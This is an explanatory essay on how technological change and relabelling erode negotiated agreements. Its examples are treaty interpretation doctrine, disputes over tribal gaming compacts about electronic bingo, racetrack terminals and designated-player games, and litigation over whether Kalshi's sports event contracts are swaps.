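# How technological reclassification erodes negotiated agreements between governments

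## How an agreement between governments comes to depend on a category

Governments write their agreements in terms of categories, promising, for example, to cut tariffs on computers or to give up missiles above a certain range. Technological reclassification happens when a product or capability comes to fall into a different category from the one the negotiators had in mind, either because it changed or because someone relabelled it. One party can then lose much of what it bargained for even though every party still obeys the text.

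For example, Native American tribes run casinos under tribal-state compacts, which are agreements between a tribe and a US state that the federal government approves. Some compacts grant exclusivity, which means the state promises that nobody else may offer slot machines. The tribe usually pays the state a share of its casino revenue in return. Suppose the state lottery then puts terminals in bars. A customer feeds in a banknote, presses a button and watches symbols line up, much as on a slot machine, but state law treats the terminal as a way of selling lottery tickets. The state has therefore kept its promise about "slot machines", even though the tribe now has to compete with the terminals.

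### Why negotiators write in categories

The tribe in this example cares about slot machines only because of the gambling revenue, and would probably prefer a promise that its revenue will not fall. No state would sign that, because revenue falls for many reasons, including recessions and bad management, and neither side could prove which one was responsible. But an inspector can check in an afternoon whether a bar contains a slot machine. So the parties make their promise about the machines and trust that this will protect the tribe's revenue.

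Negotiators in other fields also use proxies, measurable features that stand in for what the parties want to control. A missile's range stands in for the targets it threatens, and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, stands in for what the model might be able to do.

The parties lose some accuracy when they use a proxy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asked what conditions should trigger the loosening of a future limit on AI development, and concluded that accurate conditions are generally harder to verify. "Enough progress in safety" is close to what the signatories would care about, but they could argue for years over whether it had happened. A fixed expiry date is trivial to verify but is a poor measure of the danger. Finke would still put accuracy first for AI, assuming that governments come to fear AI about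 as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard at satisfying a condition, whatever its purpose. The same applies well beyond AI, because firms have a reason to design around any definition that determines who may sell what.

### Gap, overlap and drift

An agreement has a gap when something new fits none of its categories. *Futureproofing is Never Complete* (Bolton and Zwijnenburg, 2018) gives the example of unmanned ground vehicles and the UN Register, through which governments report arms transfers. Such a vehicle can fall outside the definition of an armoured combat vehicle because it was not designed to carry a squad of four or more infantrymen.

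An overlap occurs when one thing, such as the lottery terminal, fits two categories with different rules, so the choice of category decides the outcome.

Drift is harder to see because the category still applies, even though what it measures no longer tracks what the parties cared about. A cap on training compute would drift in this way because, as Finke notes, better data and algorithms would let developers keep improving their models without exceeding it.

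States can disagree about which of these problems they have, or whether they have one at all. The 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic require every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Smith, in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, found three views among the governments that administer the conventions on how this requirement applies to self-driving cars. Some held that only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, which makes at least some automated cars unlawful. Others accepted as a driver a human who picks the destination or can order the car to stop. A third view was that the driver rules do not cover such cars because the negotiators never contemplated them, which amounts to declaring a gap.

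In that case the thing itself changed. Relabelling puts an unchanged thing in a different category, as when an exchange offers a bet on a football match as an event contract, a traded contract that pays out if a stated event happens. A party to the agreement, a regulator or a firm may do the relabelling. Many cases are mixed, because a manufacturer can change a machine just enough to earn the new label. The difference matters because the party that loses out may be able to challenge a relabelling decision before a court or an agency, but may have no decision to challenge when the technology itself has changed.

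### What the parties can do when the words fall behind

Van de Put and Zwanenburg (2024), writing about weapons, sort new technologies into those that fit existing obligations, those that states can accommodate by interpretation, and those that may need new obligations. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 (FCDO, 1980) sets the rules for interpreting treaties and adding obligations. It governs agreements between sovereign states, so it does not cover tribal compacts, though a tribe and a U.S. state face much the same choices.

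The easiest course is to interpret the existing text. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a good-faith reading of the terms in their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 allows use of the negotiating record to confirm that reading, or to determine the meaning when that reading leaves it obscure or leads to an absurd result. Technological change tends to create conflicts between a term's ordinary meaning and the treaty's purpose. The side that loses from the change will argue from purpose, and the side that gains will argue from the words. Both have a point under Article 31, because purpose helps to fix what the terms mean but does not replace them.

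Under Article 31(3), interpreters must also consider later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning. Some governments that favoured automated cars filed memoranda setting out the flexible reading and changed their domestic rules to match, partly to build this kind of support. Smith adds that once automated driving is common, that fact could become a strong argument that it is lawful. A party that dislikes a new reading therefore takes a risk by staying quiet.

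Amending the treaty is cleaner but much harder. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, which means a party that has gained from the reclassification must consent to giving the gain back. In a treaty with many members, states that reject an amendment stay under the old text, so different states end up with different rules. The amendment procedure makes a large difference. Amendments to the 1949 road convention need acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none had passed as of 2020. The 1968 convention does not require parties to actively accept an amendment, and its parties had adopted several by then.

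Even so, the drafters had to be careful because forty-seven states belonged to both conventions, and an amendment saying that automated cars now count as having a driver would have implied that under the older text they do not. The tentative compromise of 2020 "deemed" the driver requirement satisfied when an automated car meets the relevant technical regulations and domestic law, and only within the territory where those apply. Governments could read this as a change if they thought the old words forbade such cars, or as a confirmation if they thought the words allowed them.

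If neither method works, a state may try to leave the treaty. Under Article 62, it may not rely on a fundamental change of circumstances unless the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the effect is "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed". A state cannot use this rule to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as well-established custom that states may invoke only in exceptional circumstances.

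Reclassification fits these tests badly. Governments that sign an agreement about technology can hardly say that they did not expect technology to change. The losing party's obligations also tend to stay the same size while the benefit it gets for them shrinks. The tribe, for example, would owe the same percentage as before. Under Article 45, a state that knows the facts and carries on as usual can lose the right to object. Under Article 65, a state that does object must notify the other parties, normally wait at least three months, and seek a peaceful settlement if any of them disputes its claim. If it succeeds, it is released from the treaty, usually from the whole of it, when it wanted the original bargain.

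Many treaties include their own terms for exit. Finke surveyed major arms and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty altogether. The agreements mainly set out how a dissatisfied state may withdraw.

### Old words with present meanings

Evolutionary interpretation, the interpretive method most often at stake when technology changes, means reading a general treaty term by its present meaning, and not only by what it covered when the parties signed. The leading judgment is *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), usually called Costa Rica v. Nicaragua, from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states.

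The San Juan River forms part of the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. An 1858 treaty gives Nicaragua sovereignty over the river and Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation on a stretch of it "con objetos de comercio". Costa Rica said that this covered boats carrying tourists. Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", so that only cargo counted. It also argued that even if the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", commerce in 1858 meant trade in goods, and there were no tourists on the river at that time.

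The Court rejected Nicaragua's translation because it made nonsense of the rest of the sentence, and because an unratified treaty that the two states had signed about four months earlier used a different phrase, "artículos de comercio", for goods. On the meaning of "comercio", the Court held that when parties use a generic term knowing that its meaning is likely to change, in a treaty made for a very long or indefinite period, they should be presumed to have intended the meaning to evolve. "Commerce" is a generic term and the 1858 treaty was perpetual, so the Court applied the present meaning. The right therefore covered carrying passengers, including tourists, as long as someone paid more than a token price.

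Costa Rica did not win on every point. It had argued that "commerce" covered nearly any dealings between people, including visits by officials bringing health care and schooling to the villages on the bank. The Court rejected this reading because the words would then limit nothing, and it held that the clause did not cover police boats or free public services.

The judges presented this reading as loyal to what the parties had intended in 1858, and they acknowledged cases that went the other way. In 1999, for example, the Court had kept to the original sense of "centre of the main channel" in a boundary agreement of 1890. As a rough guide, a broad word in a permanent treaty is presumed to be able to change in meaning, and that presumption is much weaker for a technical definition in an agreement that runs for twenty years. Human rights lawyers already knew this way of reading treaties well,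 but it had been less evident in general international law, according to a note on the judgment, *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011).

Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) relays the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's complaint that the Court was confused about what interpretation is. It seems the Court could have reached the same result more simply, by keeping the meaning of "commerce" fixed as activity for gain and treating tourism as a new instance of it. Nicaragua admitted that boats were carrying passengers on the San Juan in 1858, at a good profit. Gilbert Guillaume, a judge whom Nicaragua had appointed for the case, agreed with the Court's reading of "comercio" but for different reasons.

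Evolutionary interpretation also does not reliably favour the party harmed by technological change. It can close a gap by applying an existing obligation to something new, but it can equally expand what one side conceded. The case left Nicaragua with less control over river traffic than it said it had agreed to keep.

Negotiators who fear this outcome tend to define their terms precisely. The political scientist Justin Canfil argues in *Convergent Flexibility* (2026) that trying to remove ambiguity can make a rule harder to apply to a new technology, and that some kinds of flexible wording lead lawyers towards agreement while others lead to dispute. He tested the idea in survey experiments, whose participants wrote 280,000 words defending their professional legal opinions, and checked it against two new chemical weapons. If he is right, the kind of flexibility matters more than the choice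 between precise and flexible terms.

### Leaving the old text alone

Often nobody interprets, amends or withdraws from the old treaty, and it stays in force beside the new technology. The title of *Jurisprudential space junk*, a 2019 chapter on treaties and new technologies by the American law professor Rebecca Crootof, likens such treaties to defunct hardware that remains in orbit and can damage working equipment. Her wider research examines how technology creates a need for new rules and changes how sources of international governance develop and interact, according to the University of Richmond School of Law's profile *Rebecca Crootof*.

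The 1949 road convention shows how hard it can be to tell an obsolete agreement from one that still works. It is old, crude compared with its 1968 successor, and in practice impossible to amend. Yet in 2020 it had more members than the 1968 convention, was still gaining them, and remained important for the recognition of international driving permits.

Brian Israel, a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, goes further and defends leaving such texts alone. In *Treaty Stasis* (2014), he notes that, up to a point, the older and more successful a treaty is, the less likely its members are to update it, even though more has changed since they wrote it. He thinks this is often sensible. Reopening the text invites states to renegotiate other parts of the bargain, and some members will probably fail to ratify the result, leaving members bound by different rules where they once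 shared one set. If the treaty sets out general principles, states can handle new activities without amending it, through lighter means such as bilateral agreements or non-binding resolutions.

His main example is outer space. When he wrote, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had 103 parties. The Moon Agreement of 1979, the last treaty from the same UN committee, had 13, none of them a major space power. The committee then turned to non-binding texts. Photographing other countries from orbit was politically divisive when satellites began doing it, but the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a set of principles on it in 1986, and space agencies later built a successful disaster-relief scheme on that basis.

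Israel acknowledges that the argument does not hold where states want something that the treaty's own principles rule out. Stasis is also unnecessary where the drafters put changeable matter, such as a list of endangered species or pollutants, into an annex that members can revise without changing the rest of the treaty. But annexes need constant revision, and an article in Lawfare treats the struggle to update the Wassenaar Arrangement, a set of shared export-control lists for arms and dual-use goods, as typical of how such lists fall behind.

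He also asks whether only states strong enough to impose their own reading of an old text can be comfortable with it. He answers that the states most at ease are those that rely on the regime most. That is plausible for space, where the active states all need stable rules on ownership and liability. It is less reassuring for an exchange such as exclusivity for a share of revenue, where the party that relies most on the old text may be the one whose benefit is disappearing, and it goes on paying until the text changes.

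## Tribal gaming compacts and the machines that crossed their categories

In California v. Cabazon Band of Mission Indians (1987), the US Supreme Court ruled that California could not enforce its gambling regulations on tribal land. Congress responded a year later with the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act (IGRA), which let tribes run gambling businesses but gave states a say over casino-style games. Tribal gambling brought in $43.9 billion in 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and many tribes depend on it to fund public services because their tax bases are narrow.

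### Three classes of game

IGRA sorts games into three classes, and a game's class decides which governments regulate it. Class I covers social games for small prizes and traditional games at tribal ceremonies, which tribes regulate alone. Class II covers bingo, games similar to bingo, and card games such as poker in which players bet against one another. Tribes regulate these with the National Indian Gaming Commission, a federal agency that IGRA created, and states have no role. Class III covers everything else, including slot machines, roulette and blackjack.

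A tribe may offer Class III games only under a compact with the state. The US Department of the Interior reviews these compacts and can issue substitute rules if the state refuses to negotiate in good faith. According to the National Indian Gaming Commission's *Classification Standards for Bingo, Lotto, Other Games Similar to Bingo, Pull Tabs* (2007), states got their role partly because some members of Congress argued in 1988 that only states had experience regulating casinos.

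A state cannot charge a tribe just for signing a compact. In a letter about the Seneca Nation's compact, the Department of the Interior (2002) said it had approved payments beyond a state's regulatory costs only where the state gave the tribe "substantial exclusivity", meaning a right to offer games on better terms than non-Indian competitors. Exclusivity also helps tribes borrow. A tribe may need hundreds of millions of dollars to build a casino, and lenders want assurance that the state will not license a rival nearby, according to the trade explainer *Exclusivity Explained* (2026). Many compacts therefore let the tribe stop paying if the state breaks its promise of exclusivity.

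The class of a machine inside a tribal hall determines whether the tribe needs the state's consent to operate it, and the category of a machine outside the hall determines whether the state has kept its side of the deal.

### Bingo that came to resemble a slot machine

Congress allowed tribes to use "electronic, computer, or other technologic aids" for bingo, but it excluded slot machines and "electronic or electromechanical facsimiles of any game of chance" from Class II. It defined neither "aids" nor "facsimiles". The categories overlapped from the start, because an electronic bingo terminal could plausibly be either.

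In 1992 the Commission took its first definition of a facsimile from the Johnson Act, an older federal law against gambling machines on Indian land. The definition was broad enough to include the blower that mixes the balls in an ordinary bingo hall, so the Commission listed the blower as a permitted aid. Three federal appeals courts in practice set the regulations aside and relied on the plain meaning of the statute. One of them complained that the rules in effect defined an aid as something that is not a facsimile.

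The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took up the question in a case about MegaMania, a game that linked terminals in tribal halls across the country. A game started once at least twelve people were playing a total of at least 48 cards. Players paid 25 cents per card to enter and another 25 cents per card for every three numbers drawn, and they had eight seconds after each draw to decide whether to continue. One press of a button covered all the matching numbers on a player's cards. The first player to complete a line won up to $5,000 and ended the main game, while a side game paid for corners covered during play. The federal government tried to confiscate about twenty of these terminals from a casino in northern California. The tribe there had no compact, so the terminals were lawful only if they were Class II.

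The court rejected the government's argument that real bingo is a slow game in which people pay once for an evening's cards. In *United States v. 103 Electronic Gambling Devices*, Judge Berzon (2000) explained that IGRA sets only three tests for bingo: people play for prizes with numbered cards, they cover the numbers as they are drawn, and the first to cover a set pattern wins. MegaMania met all three, and its pace was irrelevant. The terminal was an aid rather than a facsimile because the game was "in truth being played outside the terminal", among people on a network, and one terminal was useless without the others. A facsimile would let one person play alone against a machine.

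The ruling follows the statute closely, and I think it is hard to fault as a reading of the text. Manufacturers also learned from it that they had to keep the link between players but could change the game's speed and appearance.

The National Indian Gaming Commission then rewrote its definitions around the same feature. Under its *Definitions* (2002), bingo could be wholly electronic and still fall in Class II if players competed with one another and not with the machine. Montie Deer dissented because he thought that Congress had tied facsimiles to the Johnson Act and that only Congress could change that. The majority relied on a 1988 Senate report's reference to giving tribes "maximum flexibility" in their use of technology.

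Courts had accepted linked bingo terminals. They had also accepted machines that dispense pull-tabs, paper tickets with a concealed result, even when a video screen showed the result as spinning slot-machine reels, because the ticket, not the screen, determined who won. Manufacturers soon combined these features, and by 2007 most electronic bingo systems had both linked terminals and video reels. Some were "one-touch" games, in which a single press started and completed the play. Many systems paid their main prizes for interim patterns, for which players barely competed, so the competition that made the game bingo had less and less effect on payouts.

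This is an example of drift. The test still applied because players were still on a network, but it no longer separated bingo halls from rooms full of slot machines. Several sponsors of the 1988 law had described that distinction as the dividing line.

The Commission tried to restore the distinction between game classes by regulating features. In 2006 it proposed requiring each game to release its numbers at least twice, with each release taking two seconds, and every machine to display "This is a Game of Bingo" in two-inch letters. It withdrew the plan in February 2007 after heavy comment from tribes (National Indian Gaming Commission, *Class II Definitions and Game Classification Standards; Withdrawal*, 2007). That October it proposed a softer version, which would have required players to press a button once to start and at least once more to cover their numbers and claim a prize, and would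 have let tribes keep existing machines for five years. The Commission's own study still estimated that this proposal and a companion set of technical standards would have an economic effect of $100 million or more a year.

Tribes opposed this version too, and the Commission withdrew it in 2008. The National Indian Gaming Commission's *Definition for Electronic or Electromechanical Facsimile* (2008) explains its worries. States that thought tribes were running Class III games as Class II might legalise more gambling, as Alabama was already doing. The Justice Department might sue again over machines much closer to slot machines than MegaMania was, or Congress might rewrite the law. The Commission added that its withdrawal did not mean it regarded one-touch bingo as Class II. Under new leadership, it proposed in the Federal Register (2013) that such games could be Class II, because the players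 still compete with one another however few buttons they press.

Reclassification benefited tribes here. Class III games produced about 90% of the industry's $26 billion in 2007, leaving roughly $2.6 billion for Class II. The Class II money mattered most to tribes in states that refused to sign compacts, because they could run something close to a casino without the state's consent. It also strengthened other tribes' bargaining position, since a tribe may have a tolerable alternative if a state asks too much for a compact. To states, the same change looks like the loss of a power that Congress gave them in 1988.

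### The Seneca Nation and New York's racetracks

A reclassification initially worked against the Seneca Nation. Its 2002 compact gave it the exclusive right to operate gaming devices in an area of about 10,500 square miles in western New York. In return, it owed the state a share of the "net drop", the money left in the machines after they have paid the winners. The share was 18% in the first four years, 22% in the next three and 25% in years eight to fourteen. The state also agreed to hand over the Niagara Falls convention centre for one dollar. The Nation gave the Interior Department an economic analysis that forecast more than $5 billion in revenue over the fourteen years, with less than $1 billion going to the state.

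The drafters anticipated part of the problem. In Seneca Nation and New York State's *Nation-State Gaming Compact*, "gaming device" covers both slot machines and video lottery games, so New York could not escape its promise of exclusivity by calling a slot machine a lottery terminal. But if the state broke exclusivity for one category of device, the Nation could stop paying only on that category. The one exception was a rival tribe's casino within 25 miles, which would end all payments. A racetrack terminal might therefore cost the state far less if it counted as a video lottery game than if it counted as a slot machine.

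New York's legislature had authorised video lottery terminals at racetracks in 2001, before the parties signed the compact. The Senecas' main complaint was that in 2008 three racetracks in the exclusive area, at Hamburg, Batavia and Finger Lakes, renamed themselves "casinos" and began to advertise "slot machines", as Robert Porter, the Nation's president, told a New York State Senate hearing in 2011. The Nation had also found an illegal slot-machine game called Moxie Mania in taverns. On this account, the racetracks had adopted the label that would release the Senecas from paying on their own slot machines.

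The Nation held back the payment due in June 2009 and each one after it. Porter said that the state did not reply until the Nation formally suspended all payments in August 2010, when the governor's counsel accused the Nation of retaliating for a tax on cigarettes. By October the Nation had withheld $214 million and Governor David Paterson was threatening to end the compact, according to *New York governor threatens to terminate Seneca gaming deal* (2010). The Nation had paid about $475 million before the dispute, and by September 2011 it held another $310 million in escrow. The host cities also lost money, because they received part of the state's share. The standoff had cost Niagara Falls some $60 million by the time the National Law Review published an account of it.

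The two governments settled in June 2013, but reports of the sums differ. Associated Press' *Senecas, State Reach Western NY Gambling Deal* (2013) put the withheld money at $630 million, of which Niagara Falls would get $89 million, Salamanca $34.5 million and Buffalo $15.5 million. Turtle Talk's *Seneca Nation and New York State Agree to End Gaming Dispute* (2013) reported that the Senecas would pay about $340 million and keep about $209 million, a total of about $549 million. The deal reaffirmed the Senecas' exclusivity and let the three racetracks keep their machines, as long as they did not advertise themselves as casinos.

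The Senecas recovered some money and the old wording, but the competing machines stayed. The settlement makes most sense if the name on the building affected where people gambled. If gamblers cared only about the machines, the state gave up very little. The Senecas could get this far only because they were the ones making the payments. The compact ruled out damages, and a tribe that had paid the whole sum in advance would have had much less to bargain with.

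Stopping payment on one's own reading of a compact is risky, however, as a later Seneca dispute shows, though it concerned a gap in the text rather than technology. The payment schedule ran out after year fourteen, at the end of 2016, but the compact itself continued until 2023. The Senecas stopped paying again. An arbitration panel, a federal district judge and then the Second Circuit all ruled against them, and in 2021 they owed hundreds of millions of dollars, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court rules Seneca Nation owes New York State* (2021). The Department of the Interior (2023), however, sided with the Senecas on the meaning of the text, maintaining in a letter approving a later amendment that the payments had covered only the first fourteen years.

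The compact also required New York to notify the Senecas within thirty days if it legalised a Class III game they could not yet offer, and it allowed them to add that game to their own list. This let the Senecas keep up with competitors but did not stop competitors from entering the market.

### Florida's designated players

In Florida the disputed category was banked card games. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) classifies "house banking" games such as blackjack as Class III. In these games the house plays against everyone at the table, collecting from the losers and paying the winners. A 2010 compact allowed the Seminole Tribe of Florida to offer banked card games for five years and gave it exclusivity in exchange for a share of revenue. Florida's racetracks and other licensed cardrooms could offer poker, but state law barred them from banked games.

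The cardrooms then introduced "designated player" games, in which one person at the table acted as the bank so that, on paper, the cardroom was not betting against anyone. This person often worked for an outside company that paid for the position. State regulators allowed the games and wrote rules for them.

The five-year limit on the Seminoles' banked card games did not apply if Florida let anyone else offer them. When the five years ended in 2015, the tribe kept its blackjack tables open and the dispute went to court. In November 2016 Judge Robert Hinkle ruled for the tribe in Seminole Tribe of Florida v. State of Florida. He found that designated-player games were banked games, even though the cardroom did not hold the bank. The Seminoles could therefore offer blackjack for the rest of the compact's twenty-year term.

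The ruling let the tribe keep its own games but did not remove the rival ones. In a 2017 settlement, the state promised to enforce the rules against the cardrooms, and the tribe kept paying. The tribe stopped paying in 2019, saying the state had not done enough, and Florida lost roughly $350 million a year. As in New York, being able to withhold money helped the tribe more than winning the argument over classification.

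### Where an online bet takes place

IGRA governs gambling on "Indian lands". Congress wrote it a few years before the public internet and did not address networks that reach beyond those lands. When a person elsewhere in the state places a bet by phone through a server in a tribal casino, the bet could be treated as occurring where the person is or where the server is, and that location determines whose law applies.

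In 2014 the Iipay Nation of Santa Ysabel, a tribe in southern California, offered an online bingo game that people could play from anywhere in the state. It argued that the gambling happened on its servers, on its own land, and was therefore Class II. In California v. Iipay Nation (2018) the Ninth Circuit ruled against the tribe without deciding that point. Even if all the gaming activity took place on tribal land, customers were placing bets from places where California law prohibited them, which violated the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes the ruling as requiring that a bet be legal both where the bettor "initiates" it and where the operator receives it. Otherwise a company could put its servers in the most permissive place and take bets from everywhere.

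Florida and the Seminoles tried to solve the same problem by agreement. Their 2021 compact gave the tribe control of online sports betting across the state and treated every such bet as placed on tribal land, where the tribe's servers received it. The tribe guaranteed the state at least $2.5 billion over the first five years. Two competing gambling businesses sued the Interior Department for letting the compact take effect, and in November 2021 a federal district judge ruled that a compact could not make a bet placed elsewhere in Florida count as one placed on tribal land.

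The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed that decision in West Flagler Associates v. Haaland (2023) without finding that bets placed from Miami happen on tribal land. It held that IGRA can authorise gambling only on Indian lands, but that a compact may also deal with related matters elsewhere. It also held that the deeming clause allocated jurisdiction between the state and the tribe. Whether someone in Miami could lawfully place the bet was a question of Florida law, and Florida's legislature had approved the arrangement. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

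The two rulings can be reconciled. The bettor's location counted in both, but Florida had consented to the bets and California had not. A tribe cannot move a bet onto its land by putting the server there, but it can buy the state's agreement to treat the bet as if it were made on tribal land. Interior's current rules recognise that compacts may cover statewide online betting if the provisions relate directly to gaming on Indian lands and preserve the tribe's regulatory authority.

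Online betting gives some tribes a far larger market than a casino floor. Other tribes have had to share the market. In 2021 Arizona authorised up to twenty sports-betting licences and reserved half for professional sports teams and the owners of their franchises. Exclusivity over a region is also worth less once customers can bet from home, and companies that sell sports bets as event contracts now reach those customers without a compact.

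## Sports bets sold as financial contracts

Kalshi, the largest US marketplace for event contracts, runs an exchange that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar instruments, approved in 2020. Its customers traded on matters such as inflation, the weather and elections before Kalshi added sports in January 2025. Sports made up over 90% of its trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue, according to the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026).

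Kalshi argues that these contracts are financial instruments that only the CFTC may regulate. If the courts agree, a company could take what amounts to a sports bet from a customer in any state, or inside a tribal casino, without a state licence or a tribal compact. A tribe that pays its state for exclusivity would then face a competitor that the state never approved.

### The same bet in two places

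The Ninth Circuit gave the example of a customer who thinks the Las Vegas Raiders will win a game by more than 7.5 points. She can bet on it at Caesars Sportsbook or buy a contract on it from Kalshi.

Suppose traders put the chance at one in two. Each Kalshi contract pays $1 if the Raiders win by enough and nothing otherwise, so a "yes" would trade at about 50 cents. She buys 100 of them for $50. Another customer buys "no" for the other $50, and the exchange pays the full $100 to the winner. Kalshi charges a fee, which in most of its markets in 2025 was 0.07 × contracts × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars. Her fee would be 0.07 × 100 × 0.50 × 0.50, or $1.75. A sportsbook would usually offer this bet at odds of −110, meaning a customer risks $110 to win $100.

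| | Kalshi | Sportsbook |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $50.00 plus a $1.75 fee | $52.38 |
| Customer collects if right | $100 | $100 |
| Who is on the other side | Another trader | The sportsbook |
| How the company earns money | The fee | Odds slightly worse than the true chance |

She can also sell her contracts before the game ends. If the Raiders take a big lead and the price rises to 80 cents, she can sell for $80, less a fee of $1.12, and keep a profit of about $27 whatever happens next. Past the Wire's *A Bet Is Locked. A Position Is Traded* (2026) treats this as the difference that the Ninth Circuit may have missed. The difference is real but probably small. Many sportsbooks let customers cash out early at a price the book sets, and Britain has long regulated betting exchanges as gambling, even though their customers bet against one another and trade out of their positions.

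Kalshi also sells contracts on point spreads and individual players' performance. Its "combos", like sportsbook parlays, pay more if several predictions all come true. It has advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states".

### The argument that a bet is a swap

A swap is ordinarily a deal in which two firms exchange streams of payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one, so that each can shed an unwanted risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act amended the Commodity Exchange Act to give the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on the exchanges it designates. Congress defined swaps broadly, to include any contract whose payment depends on whether an event occurs, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

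Kalshi argues that a Raiders win is an event with financial consequences for sponsors, broadcasters, the team and the local economy. Since a contract on that win also trades on a designated exchange, Kalshi concludes that it is a swap and that states cannot apply their gambling laws to it.

Kalshi could start selling sports contracts before the CFTC accepted this argument. An exchange may certify in writing that a new contract complies with the law and list it the next business day. The CFTC can then review the contract, but it has not done so for any of Kalshi's sports contracts. Under President Trump, it has taken Kalshi's side in court.

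The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument but agreed with parts of it. It held that a state may not regulate a true swap on a designated exchange, and it conceded that the definition, read in isolation, could cover a sports contract. But Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for the court, thought that people ordinarily call the World Series an event and a Dodgers victory its outcome. He also read "associated with" to require a financial consequence inherent in the event, because almost anything has some indirect financial effect. The rest of the definition concerns things such as interest rates, currencies and commodities, and firms use swaps to hedge the risks these carry. Nevada argued that a sports contract instead creates a risk for ordinary consumers who had none.

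The hardest objection for Kalshi is that another part of the same law forbids ordinary people to enter into swaps except on a designated exchange. If a bet on the Raiders is a swap on Kalshi, it is also a swap at Caesars, and every casino sportsbook customer has been breaking federal law. Nobody believes that Congress outlawed those bets in 2010. Kalshi answers that it differs from a casino because it does not take the other side of the trade, set the odds or profit when customers lose. The Ninth Circuit replied that the definition of a swap does not depend on any of this. It added that a Kalshi affiliate trades on the exchange as a market maker, standing ready to buy and sell.

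A separate problem for Kalshi is Rule 40.11, in which the CFTC banned exchanges from listing contracts that involve gaming. In 2024, while fighting the CFTC for the right to list election contracts, Kalshi argued that an election is not a game. It told a federal appeals court that the classic example of a gaming contract was one on a sporting event, and that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets". It listed its first sports contracts about two months after that filing.

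The law firm Katten notes that the court did not specifically address another branch of the definition of a swap, which covers contracts "commonly known to the trade as a swap". Judge Kenneth Lee agreed with the result but was troubled that Congress had given the CFTC discretion over gaming contracts, which suggests that Congress did not mean to ban them all. He thought the court could leave this question aside because Rule 40.11 already banned them.

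### Three appeals courts, two answers

Federal appeals courts have ruled on the question three times, each time at an early stage, when judges decide only who is likely to win.

| Court and states | Date in 2026 | Are sports contracts swaps? | Can the states enforce their gambling laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit (New Jersey) | April | Yes | No |
| Ninth Circuit (Nevada) | 28 August | No | Yes, because the contracts are not swaps |
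| Sixth Circuit (Ohio and Tennessee) | 25 September | No | Yes, and they could even if the contracts were swaps |

The Third Circuit, by two votes to one, gave "event" its dictionary meaning of something that happens and easily connected a sports result with a financial consequence. The dissenting judge, Jane Roth, objected that this definition would cover a neighbourhood ping-pong match. The majority thought that the CFTC could exclude such matches by regulation. The Ninth Circuit replied, persuasively, that a regulator would have to exclude ping-pong only if Congress had included it.

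In the Sixth Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), Judge Julia Smith Gibbons went furthest against Kalshi. She found that the contracts were not swaps, and that even if they were swaps, the Commodity Exchange Act would not displace Ohio's and Tennessee's gambling laws. The second finding would let the states win without anyone settling what "swap" means.

Lawyers at Proskauer anticipated in *Hedge or Bet?* (2026) that the split between the first two courts could bring the issue to the US Supreme Court. New Jersey has petitioned the Court to review its defeat. Ohio led 38 other states and the District of Columbia in supporting the petition, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026). The Cabazon Band, whose 1987 case led to IGRA, and the National Football League also supported it. The Ninth Circuit has since refused to rehear the Nevada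 case, according to Tupikova's *Kalshi Denied Ninth Circuit Rehearing and Enjoined on Tribal Land* (2026).

The dispute has become a conflict between governments. The law professor Steve Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, reports that the CFTC sued Utah in late October to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies. Vladeck expects that the Supreme Court will soon have to step in.

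### The tribes' case

When a state sues Kalshi or threatens to, the issue is whether a federal statute overrides state law. A tribe that relies on IGRA also has a federal statute behind it, so Kalshi has to show that another act of Congress overrides IGRA. American courts are reluctant to find that Congress repealed a law without saying so, and even more reluctant when the repeal would reduce a tribe's power to govern itself.

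Three California tribes, Blue Lake Rancheria, Chicken Ranch Rancheria and Picayune Rancheria, sued Kalshi and the broker Robinhood, which sends its customers' orders to Kalshi. They asked the court to stop Kalshi from offering anyone on their lands contracts on who would win a game or a title. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California denied the request in November 2025.

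The judge based her reasoning partly on Picayune's compact, which barred the tribe from offering certain games over the internet unless others in the state could do so, but did not mention outside companies. The other two tribes operate under rules with the same wording, which the Interior Department issued in place of a compact. The tribes argued that nobody would think to prohibit outsiders, since only the tribe may run casino-style games on its land. "Maybe", the judge wrote, but she did not think this made the omission a prohibition.

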